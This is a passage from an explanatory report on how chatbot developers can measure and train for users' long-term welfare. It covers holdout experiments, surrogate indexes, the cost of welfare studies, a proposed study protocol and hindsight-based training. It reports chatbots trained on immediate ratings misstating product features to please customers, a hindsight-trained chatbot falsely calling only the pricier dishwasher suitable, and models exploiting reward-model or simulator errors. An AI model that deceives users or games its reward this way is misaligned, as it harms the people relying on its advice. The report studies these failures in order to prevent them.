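The developer would still need to know what each user wants. None of these experiments randomized people's goals, and Shen and Tamkin told their programmers to work as fast as they could. An engineer in a hurry and a student learning to code might type the same request and both give the reply a thumbs-up, so the developer would have to ask about their goals or infer them from the rest of the conversation.

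## How can a distant outcome guide a decision made today?

A study mode's effect on exam scores might take weeks to appear, and a chatbot's effect on friendships or professional skills could take many months. Companies rarely wait that long to decide whether to release a change. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) draws on the experience of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. It reports that platforms with over 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, that some of these platforms run more than 100,000, and that a typical experiment lasts between three days and three months.

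A company can take later outcomes into account by keeping some users on an old version for months, predicting the later outcome from early measurements, or scoring a new version before anyone has used it. Companies have mostly used these methods to predict use and revenue. A developer who wants to predict user welfare has to measure it at some point, which costs more than measuring use or revenue.

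### Keeping some users on the old version

A holdout is a randomly chosen group of users who keep an old version of a product after everyone else has moved to a new one. The company can then see effects that appear after an ordinary test would have ended.

Sigerson and colleagues describe several cases in which the early results were the opposite of the later ones. For one group of users, Facebook switched off some of the signals it uses to rank low-quality posts lower, including one for clickbait. After a month these users were more active than other users by most measures, but after two years they were less active. YouTube made the opposite change and ranked "trashy" videos lower. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above that of a holdout group.

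Most of the experts thought such reversals were rare, and that published research overstates how common they are because they make interesting stories. Microsoft once looked for an experiment in which a statistically significant result later became significant in the opposite direction, and could not find one. The experts said reversals are more common for a few kinds of change, including changes to the quality of content. Making a chatbot more flattering may be most like a change in content quality.

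The evidence that reversals are rare has two weaknesses. Companies usually stop tests that have very large effects, so the tests that run for months are not typical. The experts also compared early business measures with later ones. A change that raises use in the first week may usually raise it after six months too, but we can't tell from that whether users are better off.

### How Google measured what users had learned

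A simple holdout can show that two groups behave differently, but not whether the users have changed or are just reacting to different products. To separate these explanations for search ads, Google used the same idea as the supermarket experiment in Chile (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015, *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*). People who see many poor ads may learn to ignore ads in general, an effect called ads blindness. Good ads can have the opposite effect.

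At the end of a test, Google gave both groups identical ads, so any remaining difference in how often they clicked had to come from what they had seen before. But this gave no results until the test was over, so the researchers added another comparison:

1. One group of users gets the new ad setting every day, usually for about three months. (Google identifies them by cookies, small files that let a website recognize a browser.)
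2. A much larger pool of users keeps the old setting.
3. Each day, Google draws a new random sample from the pool and gives it the new setting for that day only.
4. Google compares the two groups that have the new setting that day. They see the same kind of ads, so a difference in clicks reflects what the long-exposed group has learned.

Hohnhold and colleagues tracked ten changes this way. In each case, users' willingness to click moved quickly at first and then leveled off, roughly following this curve:

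learned change after t days = L × (1 − 0.5^(t / h))

L is the final change, and h is the half-life, the number of days it takes to reach half of that change. Sigerson and colleagues consulted experts, who estimated a half-life of around a month for a similar case, the effect of changes in content ranking on how many people use a social media platform each day. If that effect follows the same curve, a seven-day test captures only 15% of the final change, compared with 88% for a three-month test.

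A hypothetical example shows how this can mislead a company. Suppose extra ads raise clicks by 6% at first, but users gradually become 8% less willing to click, with half of the remaining decline occurring every 30 days. After a week, clicks are still up by 4.7%, but they eventually settle 2.5% below their original level, because 1.06 × 0.92 is about 0.975.

In 2011, these studies led Google to change the auction that determines which ads appear, giving more weight to whether users were satisfied after clicking. They also led Google to cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which the researchers say was good for both users and the business. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, report that the quality of the ads people had already seen or clicked drove their learning.

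Each three-month study gave the researchers only one data point for predicting the effects of future changes, and they found changes to the page's look much harder to predict than changes to the ads. They also measured clicks, which show whether people have lost patience with ads but not how their lives are going. But a company can use a holdout to study welfare too. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis describes using a holdout group on Facebook's testing platform to study how ads affect users' welfare.

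To apply Google's design to a chatbot, a developer could give one group a flattering version for three months and give the same version to a new sample of other users each day, for that day only. If the three-month group asked for reassurance more often than the one-day users, that would suggest the flattery had changed them. Memory would complicate the comparison, because the chatbot may have stored different information about people it had flattered for three months. The developer would have to switch memory off for both groups or accept that the result mixes changes in the users with changes in what the chatbot has stored about them.

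### Predicting the later outcome from early ones

Economists and medical researchers often use an early measurement, called a surrogate, to predict an outcome they can't wait for. For example, doctors testing a cancer drug may measure tumor size before they know how long patients survive. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) describes how to combine several surrogates into one prediction. The method requires two datasets. The first comes from an experiment and contains early measurements and whether each person received the treatment, but not the later outcome. The second comes from other people and contains early measurements and the later outcome, but not who received the treatment.

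The researchers use the second dataset to calculate an index for each person in the experiment:

index = average later outcome among people with the same early measurements and background

They then compare the two groups in the experiment:

estimated long-term effect = average index with treatment − average index without it

If the relationships are linear, researchers can calculate the estimate by multiplying the effect on each early measurement by that measurement's weight in the second dataset, then adding the results. Suppose smaller classes raise math scores by 2 points and reading scores by 3. If past records link each math point to a rise of 0.4 percentage points in the high school graduation rate and each reading point to a rise of 0.2, the predicted effect on graduation is 2 × 0.4 + 3 × 0.2, or 1.4 percentage points.

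For this to give the right answer, three assumptions have to hold:

- *Unconfoundedness:* the two groups in the experiment are alike apart from the treatment, once the researchers adjust for background. Random assignment takes care of this.
- *Surrogacy:* once we know a person's early measurements and background, knowing whether they got the treatment doesn't help predict the later outcome. This fails if the treatment also works in some way that the early measurements miss.
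- *Comparability:* people with the same early measurements and background have the same later outcomes, on average, in both datasets. A World Bank blog post gives a doubtful case, in which researchers predict the long-term effects of job training in Guatemala from employment records in Mexico.

### Nine years of job training

Athey and colleagues tested the index on GAIN, a program that helped welfare recipients in California find work. In a trial in Riverside in the late 1980s, 4,405 people were eligible for the program and 1,040 were in a control group. Over the next nine years, the program raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points.

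The researchers then set aside Riverside's later results and tried to predict them from the early results, using the records of 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego. They compared the index with a naive estimate, which assumes that the average effect so far will continue.

| Quarters of early data | Naive estimate (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
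| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

After a year and a half, the index was close to the true 6.4 points, while the naive estimate was almost twice as high. The program's effect was large at first but later faded, and the index accounted for how early jobs don't always last.

But Athey and colleagues knew that six quarters were enough only because they already had the nine-year result. With three quarters, the index would have been a third too low. They suggest that researchers build a library of indexes that have worked for particular kinds of program, for others to reuse.

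The estimate also depends heavily on the assumptions. With six quarters of data, the surrogacy assumption passed a statistical test, but comparability failed one, even though the estimate came out close. Without assuming surrogacy, the researchers could say only that the effect was between −18.6 and 12.4 points. Without assuming comparability, the range was −7.6 to 19.4, so in either case the program could have been harmful or very good.

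### When the index gets the sign wrong

Suppose a chatbot developer wants to predict users' well-being after six months, measured on a validated scale. As its only surrogate, the developer uses the number of days a week on which people open the chatbot. In past data, each extra day goes with well-being that is 0.02 standard deviations higher. A new version raises use by half a day a week, so the predicted effect is:

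0.02 × 0.5 = +0.01

The new version also makes people more dependent on the chatbot, which lowers their well-being by 0.04 standard deviations. The true effect is:

0.01 − 0.04 = −0.03

The developer would release the new version expecting a small benefit, but users would end up worse off. Surrogacy fails here because dependence affects well-being in a way that active days don't capture. More data would make the prediction more precise but wouldn't correct it. Sigerson and colleagues warn that estimates from an index can look more trustworthy than they are, because their confidence intervals are often much narrower than those of direct measurements of the later outcome.

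The developer could correct the prediction in this example by also giving users a short questionnaire on dependence. If the new version raised dependence by 0.2 standard deviations, and past data linked a rise of that size to a fall of 0.04 in well-being, the index would correctly predict a change of −0.03. This works only if the developer thinks of dependence in advance and has past data in which it varied.

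The link between use and well-being might not be causal either. People with more free time may both use a chatbot more and feel better. If so, the extra half day doesn't make them feel better, and the true effect is −0.04. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 21-month experiment on ads at the music service Pandora. When researchers tried to recover its results from ordinary usage data, several statistical methods gave biased answers, sometimes with the wrong sign.

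An index tends to work better when the surrogate is an early measurement of the outcome itself. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used 14 days of data from tests at Netflix to predict results after 63 days. The predictions and the actual results led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. However, choosing versions by the index would have caught only 65% of those with a clear gain at 63 days, and about a fifth of the versions chosen would have had no clear gain. These figures can all be true only if few versions had a clear gain, in which case a rule of rejecting every version would also have been right most of the time.

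*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) gives a more direct reason to use an index. After the first month, an index closely matched a treatment's effect on 18-month revenue. Choosing whom to treat by their revenue over the first one to six months did not clearly beat the company's existing policy.

For chatbots, the equivalent would be to use early well-being as a surrogate for later well-being. Even this calls for caution, because in two of the trials described earlier, mood right after a conversation was a poor predictor of well-being weeks later.

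### Scoring a version before anyone uses it

A surrogate index still requires some users to try the new version. In September 2026, Li and colleagues at Meta published a method that compares candidate versions before that point:

1. A model learns from past conversations to predict whether a user will start a new session within six hours of the last one.
2. Each candidate version replies to the same 4,832 prompts taken from stored conversations, and the model scores every reply.
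3. A formula converts the difference in average score between the candidate and the current version into a predicted change in engagement over a seven-day A/B test. It also uses three other facts known in advance, such as whether the candidate is a more or less capable class of model.

Li and colleagues fixed the formula and then checked it against 113 comparisons from eight later experiments. It predicted a clear rise or fall in engagement in 75 of them. The A/B tests found a clear change in 68, and the prediction was right in 58. They summarize this with F1, a score that penalizes both false alarms and missed changes:

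F1 = 2 × correct predictions / (predictions made + real changes)

That is 2 × 58 / (75 + 68), or 81.1%. When engagement clearly rose or fell, the formula never predicted the opposite.

The formula's F1 was 97.1% when the two versions came from different capability classes, but 66.7% when they came from the same one. Much of its success came from knowing the class, since the scores alone pointed in the wrong direction in 31 of the 35 comparisons between classes. Meta uses the method to choose among training checkpoints and system prompts, which mostly means comparing versions in the same class. The formula was not clearly better than the scores alone in those comparisons.

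None of this tests whether users benefit. A user might return within six hours because a recipe worked, or because the chatbot left out the oven temperature. Li and colleagues make a similar point and say the method should not be used to decide launches or measure welfare.

Pinterest, where people browse and save images, looked for early signs that occasional users would start returning regularly. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) studied people who had used the service at most one day a week for two weeks. About 4% of them used it at least three days a week over the next two weeks. The team screened roughly a thousand measures of behavior to see which ones came before this change.

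People who see more images also click on more, which made a high number of clicks look like a good sign. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of images seen, clicking at a higher rate than usual for that person was a bad sign. Saving images and exploring related ones in depth remained good signs. These are correlations, so the researchers tested the signals by using them as rewards in the ranking system. In experiments lasting three to four weeks, rewarding deeper exploration raised the number of sessions with a meaningful action by 0.24% among core users and 0.48% among others.

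A penalty for images that people opened and quickly closed was less successful at first. The team counted any view under one second as a sign of disappointment. Average results on the home page improved, but longer measurement showed that engagement and retention were falling among less active users, who seem to judge images faster. The team halved the threshold for these users, and the trend became positive for both more and less active users.

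Pinterest's approach goes further than Meta's because it changes what users see and then tests the effect in an experiment. Its final measures are still activity and return visits, so it could make the service more absorbing without improving users' lives.

### What it costs to measure welfare

An experiment on well-being needs a lot of people, because a chatbot is only one of many things that affect how they feel. For two equal groups, the number needed in each is approximately:

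people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the smallest effect worth detecting, in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 comes from 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d if it exists.

Asking people the same questions before the experiment reduces the number of participants needed, because much of the variation between people is already there at the start. If the first and last scores correlate at r, the developer can multiply the number of participants by 1 − r², which is 0.51 when r is 0.7.

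| Effect to detect | Per group, final survey only | Per group, with a baseline survey (r = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 800 |
| 0.05 | 6,270 | 3,200 |
| 0.03 | 17,400 | 8,900 |

Detecting the harm of 0.03 in the earlier example would therefore take almost 18,000 people in total, even with a baseline survey. An average effect as small as 0.05 can still matter because it can hide a larger effect on a minority. If a version lowered well-being by half a standard deviation for one user in ten and left everyone else unaffected, the average effect would be −0.05.

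A large company has enough users to run a study of this size. Suppose it wants 3,200 people in each of two groups at the end and expects 30% to drop out. It has to recruit about 4,570 per group, and if 2% of the people it invites agree to take part, it needs to send about 460,000 invitations. For a service with a billion users, that is under 0.05% of them. A startup with 100,000 users could not run the same study, and might have to join with others or look only for larger effects.

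Dropout is a bigger problem than it seems from these numbers. If the one in ten people harmed by the version all left and ignored the final survey, the developer would find no effect among those who remained. Recruiting more people would not help. The developer has to contact people who have stopped using the chatbot, preferably by email or phone, and pay them to answer. It should also report how many people dropped out of each group, since a difference between the groups can bias the result, as may have happened in the British trial of an AI tutor.

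Self-reports have their own weaknesses. People forget, get used to their circumstances and may give the answers they think the researcher wants. A chatbot could also influence the answers if it asks the questions, especially if one of the versions being compared is warmer than the other. A separate survey avoids that problem, and tests of what people can do provide some evidence that doesn't depend on self-reports.

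Companies often run ordinary A/B tests under their general terms of service. A study that links private conversations to answers about depression or loneliness is more intrusive, so the developer should ask for explicit consent and let people withdraw. It should store survey answers apart from conversations, limit who can link the two, and keep both out of advertising systems. Randomly assigning participants after they consent still makes the comparison fair, but they may differ from people who refuse, so the result may not apply to everyone else.

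### A protocol for a chatbot developer

The following protocol combines the methods in this section and the trials described earlier. No single source proposes it, and its thresholds are illustrative. It is for changes that could plausibly affect users over months, such as a warmer personality, a new kind of memory or a new reward based on users' ratings.

1. **Choose the outcomes first.** Before the study begins, the developer publishes its main outcome (for example, a validated well-being score after six months), a few secondary ones and the decision rule. This prevents it from picking whichever result looks best.

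2. **Invite a sample of all account holders.** A test that includes only people who show up during one week will miss many occasional users. Someone who opens the chatbot on one random day a month has about a 23% chance of being included, while a daily user is certain to be.

3. **Assign people at random and keep the difference constant.** A company may release several new models in six months, so it can't freeze the chatbot for that long. It can instead give both groups each new model, trained with the disputed reward for one group and without it for the other. The study then tests the reward and not one version of the chatbot.

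4. **Survey people before assignment and after one, three and six months.** The survey covers mood, loneliness, relationships and dependence on the chatbot. At the start it also asks which skills people want to keep or improve. Everyone gets the later surveys, including people who have left.

5. **Test some skills without the chatbot.** People who want to write better might draft a short letter, and programmers might look for a mistake in some code. A worse score counts as harm only if the person said at the start that they wanted to keep that skill.

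6. **Ask about regret later.** A month after a randomly chosen conversation in which the user sought advice, the developer shows them a summary. It asks whether they followed the advice, what happened and whether they would want the same advice again. Choosing conversations at random matters because people who rate a reply at the time are unusual.

7. **Give both groups the same version at the end.** The developer uses the last four weeks to check whether the earlier version changed what people ask for or how they rate frank replies.

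8. **Report new, established and heavy users separately.** The developer sorts people by their use before the study, as Anderson and Simester did with catalog customers, because the new version may itself turn some people into heavy users. Detecting an effect of 0.05 in each of the three groups takes about 19,200 people at the end of the study.

In the meantime, the developer can use short-term results to decide whether to offer the change to a limited number of users. After six months, the 95% confidence interval for the effect on well-being determines what happens next:

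- If the whole interval is below zero, the developer withdraws the change, however much users like it.
- If the interval includes zero but rules out any harm greater than 0.05 standard deviations, the developer can decide on the basis of ratings and use.
- If the interval includes both zero and a harm greater than 0.05, the developer keeps the release limited and extends the study.
- If the whole interval is above zero, the developer can keep the change even if early ratings or use were slightly lower.

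With 3,200 people per group and a baseline survey, the interval extends about 0.035 on either side of the estimate. The rule would then work like this:

| Estimated effect | 95% interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| +0.06 | 0.025 to 0.095 | Keep, even if early ratings fell |
| +0.01 | −0.025 to 0.045 | Decide on ratings and use |
| −0.03 | −0.065 to 0.005 | Keep the release limited and extend the study |
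| −0.06 | −0.095 to −0.025 | Withdraw |

The developer applies the first rule to each of the three groups, so that a benefit to most people can't hide harm to heavy users. Even if the change does nothing, there is about a 7% chance that at least one group will seem harmed. That risk seems acceptable, since the company can retest a feature it rejected because of a false alarm.

The rule can't settle a conflict between outcomes. If a version makes people feel better but leaves them less able to write on their own, someone has to judge which matters more. The developer could set a separate limit for each outcome in advance, or let users choose between the versions after telling them what the study found.

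A developer that repeats such studies can also learn which early measurements predict later welfare. Sigerson and colleagues prefer to build an index of early measurements from experiments rather than from ordinary usage data, but they note that this requires at least as many long experiments as the index has components. An index with three early measurements would need at least three six-month studies, and probably many more to be reliable. Once the developer has several studies, it can test its decision rules against them. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how Netflix used 123 past tests to compare launch rules and then adopted a new measure.

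Even a well-tested index can stop predicting the long-term outcome once people try to raise it. One of the experts described a company that finds that users active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60. If the company then sends everyone a notification every seven days, more users will be active on day 7, but they may be no more likely to stay. A model trained to raise an early measure of welfare could find similar shortcuts, and it would try far more of them than a marketing team could.

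## How can a model be trained on later outcomes?

A developer can use a six-month study to choose the better of two finished chatbots. But training a chatbot requires a score for each reply it tries out, and the developer can't wait months for each score. Researchers have tried to supply these scores by simulating what happens after a reply, predicting later outcomes, and planning ahead. Anthropic and OpenAI also write descriptions of how a chatbot should treat people's interests and use them in training.

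### The long-horizon objective

Apart from the penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, RLHF tries to make this as large as possible:

average of r(x, y)

A developer who wanted to improve users' later lives would replace the score for a single reply with a sum over time:

average of [w(0) + γ × w(1) + γ² × w(2) + … + γ^T × w(T)]

Here w(t) is the user's welfare in week t, T is the last week that counts, and γ sets how much less each later week counts. The developer has to decide what w measures. A model trained to raise students' mood might give them the answer to a geometry problem, while one trained to raise their exam scores might give a hint.

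Liang and colleagues define a user's utility in the same form and prove a limit on how much a developer can miss by measuring outcomes for only the first N weeks. If weekly welfare always stays within a fixed range, later weeks account for at most γ^(N+1) of the largest possible difference in utility between two chatbots. With a weekly γ of 0.9, a developer who stops measuring outcomes after a year misses at most 0.4% of that difference. With a γ of 0.99, where a week's weight halves about every 16 months, the developer could miss up to 59%.

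The objective is easy to write down but hard to train on. Suppose someone gets ten replies a day and fills in a well-being survey after three months. The developer then has one score for about 900 replies and has to work out which of them raised or lowered it. Other things in the person's life will also have affected the score. If one style of reply raised later well-being by 0.01 standard deviations, the developer would need about 157,000 people per group to detect the effect, according to the sample-size formula given earlier.

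Most users would never fill in the survey. Anderson and colleagues argue that when feedback on the real goal is this sparse and noisy, training shifts toward whatever signal is plentiful, such as engagement.

By the time the surveys come back, the company may also have retired the model that wrote the replies. The data would still be useful, because a reward model trained on old replies can score new ones. But its scores will be least reliable for replies unlike those it was trained on, and a newer chatbot is likely to write some of those.

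### Showing the rater what happened next

The simulated shopper who was told that two televisions had 8K resolution comes from an experiment on hindsight feedback. Liang and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, or RLHS. It works like this:

1. A simulated customer with a firm requirement, such as 8K resolution, asks a chatbot about three products. The chatbot can see a table of their features and prices, but the customer can't see the features.
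2. The customer buys one of the products or leaves without buying.
3. A language model simulates the outcome, and the customer learns whether the purchase meets the requirement.
4. The customer compares this visit with one to another shop's chatbot and chooses the better service. The developer trains on these choices.

For comparison, the team trained chatbots on choices that customers made without the third step. They collected 11,000 choices for each task and measured each customer's "true utility". This is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something that fails the requirement. For a suitable purchase, it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $950 when the cheapest suitable product costs $770 scores 0.81.

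The team trained some chatbots with a reward model, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), and others directly on the stored choices, using direct preference optimization (DPO). These are the results for Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1:

| Algorithm | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
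| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

An average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something that didn't meet their requirement, yet customers gave the service almost perfect ratings. Immediate feedback did more damage with PPO, perhaps because the chatbot could keep trying new claims and find the ones that pleased customers most.

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of a slightly newer model, Llama 3 8B, on 200 people. Each person shopped for one product with one of the chatbots, rated the service, learned whether the purchase met the requirement and rated the service again.

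| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (returning the purchase) | 64% | 23% |

A developer who looked only at the first ratings would have thought the chatbots equally good. But the study took participants about five minutes, and they learned the outcome immediately. They were also shopping for an imaginary television, so a bad choice didn't affect them afterward. The experiment shows the value of knowing a fact that the chatbot had misstated, but it doesn't test whether people would judge advice about their lives differently after several months.

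A chatbot trained with this method could still mislead customers about the products they didn't buy. In one example, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two of the three models had them, one at $950 and the other at $770, but the chatbot trained with hindsight said that only the $950 one was suitable. The customer bought it, found that it had the right racks and had no reason to complain. In this version of the method, called partial hindsight, customers learn only about the product they bought. With "oracle" hindsight, they learn about all three, and their satisfaction matched true utility more closely.

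People usually have only partial hindsight in real life. Someone who leaves a job on a chatbot's advice finds out how the new job goes, but not whether the old one would have improved.

### Counting the rest of the conversation

A simpler way to take later outcomes into account is to judge a reply by how the whole conversation turns out. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a user who asks for a program to split a text file into words. One reply gives a complete program but guesses at several details, and another asks what the user wants. A language model that judged each reply on its own preferred the complete program. That program was wrong, while the question led to a correct one a few messages later.

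To take this into account, the researchers had another language model, GPT-4o mini, play a user with a hidden goal. For each possible reply, it continued the conversation for up to three more turns. The reply's score was then:

average over continuations of [task success + interactivity − length penalty]

Task success measures whether the final document, program or answer is good. A language model judges interactivity. The length penalty grows with the amount of text the user has to read and write, and is capped at 1. Looking two turns ahead gave most of the benefit with a reasonable amount of computation.

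The researchers trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B and compared it with the original model instructed to ask questions. They report that the trained model performed tasks 18.5% better on average. The absolute gains were modest. The share of programs that passed their tests rose from 11% to 13%, and the share of mathematics answers that were correct rose from 12.5% to 16.5%.

In a user study, 201 people each wrote a document with one of the chatbots. Those who used the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied and spent 10.4% less time than those who used the original. One person said that the original model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything", while some praised the trained one for raising points they hadn't considered. Others complained that it asked for information they had already given. In a separate test, the trained model asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions,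 up from 16%, but also on about 28% of clear ones, up from 10%.

The reward here covers a few more minutes than in ordinary RLHF, but nothing after the conversation ends. For some users, it may even favor the wrong behavior. Making a student work through a proof takes a longer conversation than writing the proof out, so the length penalty favors writing it out. A developer could redefine task success as "the student can solve the next problem alone", but would then need a simulated student that learns as real students do.

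### How good does the simulator have to be?

The benefit of training on simulated outcomes depends partly on the quality of the simulator. Liang and colleagues used a fairly large model, Llama 3.1 70B, to play the customer and simulate outcomes. When they simulated outcomes with the much smaller Llama 2 7B, true utility with PPO fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 from immediate feedback. They attribute this advantage to the chatbot's inability to influence the simulator's mistakes. Training on immediate feedback can reward the chatbot for raising a customer's expectations, but nothing the chatbot says changes the simulated television.

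This protects against a chatbot that exploits the simulator's mistakes, whether on purpose or by trial and error, but not against a simulator that is consistently wrong in one direction. Suppose a frank reply about a quarrel leads to a reconciliation 60% of the time and a flattering reply 40% of the time. If the simulator's errors are random, they tend to cancel out over thousands of examples, and training will favor frankness. But if the simulator overestimates how much confidence helps people make up, it might predict reconciliation 70% of the time after flattery and 60% after frankness. Training would then favor flattery, and running more simulations wouldn't help.

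Liang and colleagues checked their simulated customer against people in ten scenarios, with 30 people in each. It preferred the same shop as the majority in every scenario, and its actions matched people's 95% of the time. Shopping is an easy case, though, because a table of features determines whether the purchase was suitable, and nobody has a comparable table for how a piece of advice affects a friendship six months later.

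*PersonaChatBench* (2026) shows that a result can depend heavily on one detail of a simulated user. It tested 19 models that made selections for simulated travelers. Models that earned a higher reward for their choices tended to meet fewer of the travelers' needs, with a rank correlation of −0.63 (−1 would mean exactly opposite rankings). This looks like strong evidence that the reward conflicts with what users need.

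However, most of the pattern came from one type of traveler's need for a brief reason and a chance to respond before the model made a final choice. Without that need, the correlation was −0.27 and no longer statistically clear. The simulated traveler mentioned this need in 92.7% of the cases where it applied. The researchers had marked two other needs as critical, but the traveler mentioned them in only 13.5% and 2.3% of the cases where they applied. A chatbot trained with this traveler would get far more practice with the first need than with the critical ones.

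To test whether a simulator can predict outcomes months ahead, a developer would have to compare its predictions with what happened to real users. This requires the slow follow-up that simulation was meant to avoid, but the test needs far fewer people than training a chatbot on real outcomes alone.

### Waiting for users' own verdicts

A developer could also keep ordinary RLHF but train the reward model on later judgments. For example, users in the six-month protocol are asked a month later whether they would want the same advice again, and the reward model could be trained on their answers. It would then give the chatbot immediate feedback by predicting what people will think later.

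No developer appears to have published results from doing this with real users. The closest case is probably the mental-health chatbot Ash, whose training signal includes predictions of whether users return within days, but returning isn't the same as judging that the advice was good. Other recent work stays closer to the conversation:

- *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that calculates a reward from the user's next message. The reward falls if the user sounds dissatisfied or has to repeat a preference.
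- The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, describes conversational training based on people's choices between replies and their ratings of nine qualities, such as whether the model understood the request.
- *PRMB* (2026) introduces a test of whether reward models agree with counselors about replies in long dialogues based on cognitive behavioral therapy. This covers more of the conversation, but the judgment is still an expert's prediction, not the client's later experience.

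A large company could probably collect enough later judgments from users. If a million users a year each judged one old conversation, the company would have as many examples as Meta used to train its reward model on "love" reactions. Asking users about one piece of advice also avoids much of the noise in a general well-being score, because they can leave out the effects of a new job or an illness.

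Users can still be wrong about what the advice did. Someone who adopted a false belief during a conversation may still hold it a month later and rate the chatbot highly because of it. Someone who followed bad advice may also defend the decision. The developer would therefore still need the protocol's tests of skill.

A reward model trained on general well-being scores could make a different mistake. People who ask about grief will probably be less happy a month later than people who ask about holidays, whatever the chatbot replies. If the reward model learns this pattern, the chatbot can raise its score by steering people away from grief. To avoid this, the developer can first predict each user's later well-being from what was known before the reply, then reward only the difference:

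credit for the reply = later well-being − well-being predicted beforehand

This removes much of the effect of the topic. The developer should also choose at random between acceptable replies, because otherwise one style of reply may go to people who were already doing better.

Anderson and colleagues describe three kinds of long-horizon training signal. The one that takes the fewest resources is a score for each reply, based on behavior that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping someone see another person's point of view. Researchers would first have to show that these scores predict outcomes that matter. Training a value model, which predicts from the conversation so far how it will turn out, takes more resources. Comparing whole sequences of conversations by their results, for example by preferring those that end with less regret, takes the most.

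A value model can give feedback at every turn while the developer waits for the real outcome. One established technique, potential-based shaping, adds this bonus:

bonus for a turn = γ × prediction after the turn − prediction before it

Suppose γ is 1 and the predicted chance of a good outcome starts at 0.5, rises to 0.7 after one reply and falls to 0.4 after the next. The bonuses are +0.2 and −0.3. When the real outcome arrives, the developer sets the prediction to zero, which adds a final −0.4. The bonuses total −0.5 whatever the chatbot replies, so they can speed up learning without changing which behavior is best. This holds only if the developer also trains on the real outcome. If the developer trains on the predictions alone, the chatbot can learn to exploit their errors.

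Anderson and colleagues give the example of someone who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" may be a reasonable answer once, but repeating it for weeks can delay an honest look at the situation. A rater who sees one reply at a time won't penalize that repetition, but a method that compares whole sequences of replies could.

### Planning when not to help

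The methods described so far change how a reply is scored. In *When not to help*, Steyvers and Mayer (2025) look at whether an assistant should give advice at all. Their example is a car that gives a collision warning every time its driver parks in their own garage. The driver learns to ignore the warnings, including those that matter.

In their model, a person makes a series of decisions. They always get familiar ones right, but get unfamiliar ones right only 30% of the time without help. The assistant's advice is always correct, and the person follows it with probability θ, which changes over time:

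- Advice the person didn't need multiplies θ by 0.7.
- Advice that prevents a mistake moves θ 30% of the way toward 1. So does a mistake the person makes after ignoring advice or getting none.

Suppose θ starts at 1 and the assistant gives five pieces of unnecessary advice. This lowers θ to 0.7⁵, or about 0.17. If the person then faces an unfamiliar decision, they have only a 42% chance of getting it right with the assistant's advice. They would have been certain to get it right if they had still been listening.

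The assistant can't observe θ, so it estimates it from the person's successes and mistakes. It then looks several steps ahead and chooses whether to advise, aiming to maximize the number of correct decisions, discounted by a factor (γ) of 0.95 per decision. In an illustrative simulation with 100 decisions, people made the right choice 91% of the time with this policy, 85% with constant advice and 77% with no advice.

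Steyvers and Mayer have not tested the model on people. It also assumes that people's abilities never change, so the assistant stays silent only to keep their attention, not to let them learn. In one variation of the model, people got familiar decisions right 80% of the time, and the best policy was to give advice every time. A math teacher might instead let students who have nearly mastered a skill practice alone.

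A developer could account for learning by adding a rule that people's accuracy rises when they practice without help. The planner would then allow some mistakes now when practice would lead to more correct decisions later. The number allowed would depend on the assumed rate of learning, so the developer would need evidence for that rate from experiments like those on tutoring.

### Principles in place of votes

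A company can also decide in advance how a chatbot should treat users' long-term interests and train it to act accordingly. In an early version of this approach, called Constitutional AI, a language model uses written principles to criticize and compare replies, and the company trains a reward model on its judgments. The company replaces the votes of many raters with its own written standard, as interpreted by a model.

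*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard that Anthropic uses in training Claude. When Claude responds to a request, it should weigh the user's well-being among other considerations, including "the long-term flourishing of the user and not just their immediate interests". It should also avoid flattery and not encourage heavy use or reliance that isn't in the person's interest.

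Claude is meant to judge reliance by whether the person would endorse it on reflection, which is the considered-preference standard of user welfare. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, so Claude can supply it. If the person has said that they want to improve their skills, Claude should treat the request differently. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support too.

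OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it revised in October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says that models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. It says its current models don't yet fully follow the new version, and it is exploring new ways to train them on it.

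OpenAI's Model Spec now has five core values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. It addresses users' long-term interests partly through two of the others. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and minimizing harm includes accounting for foreseeable consequences.

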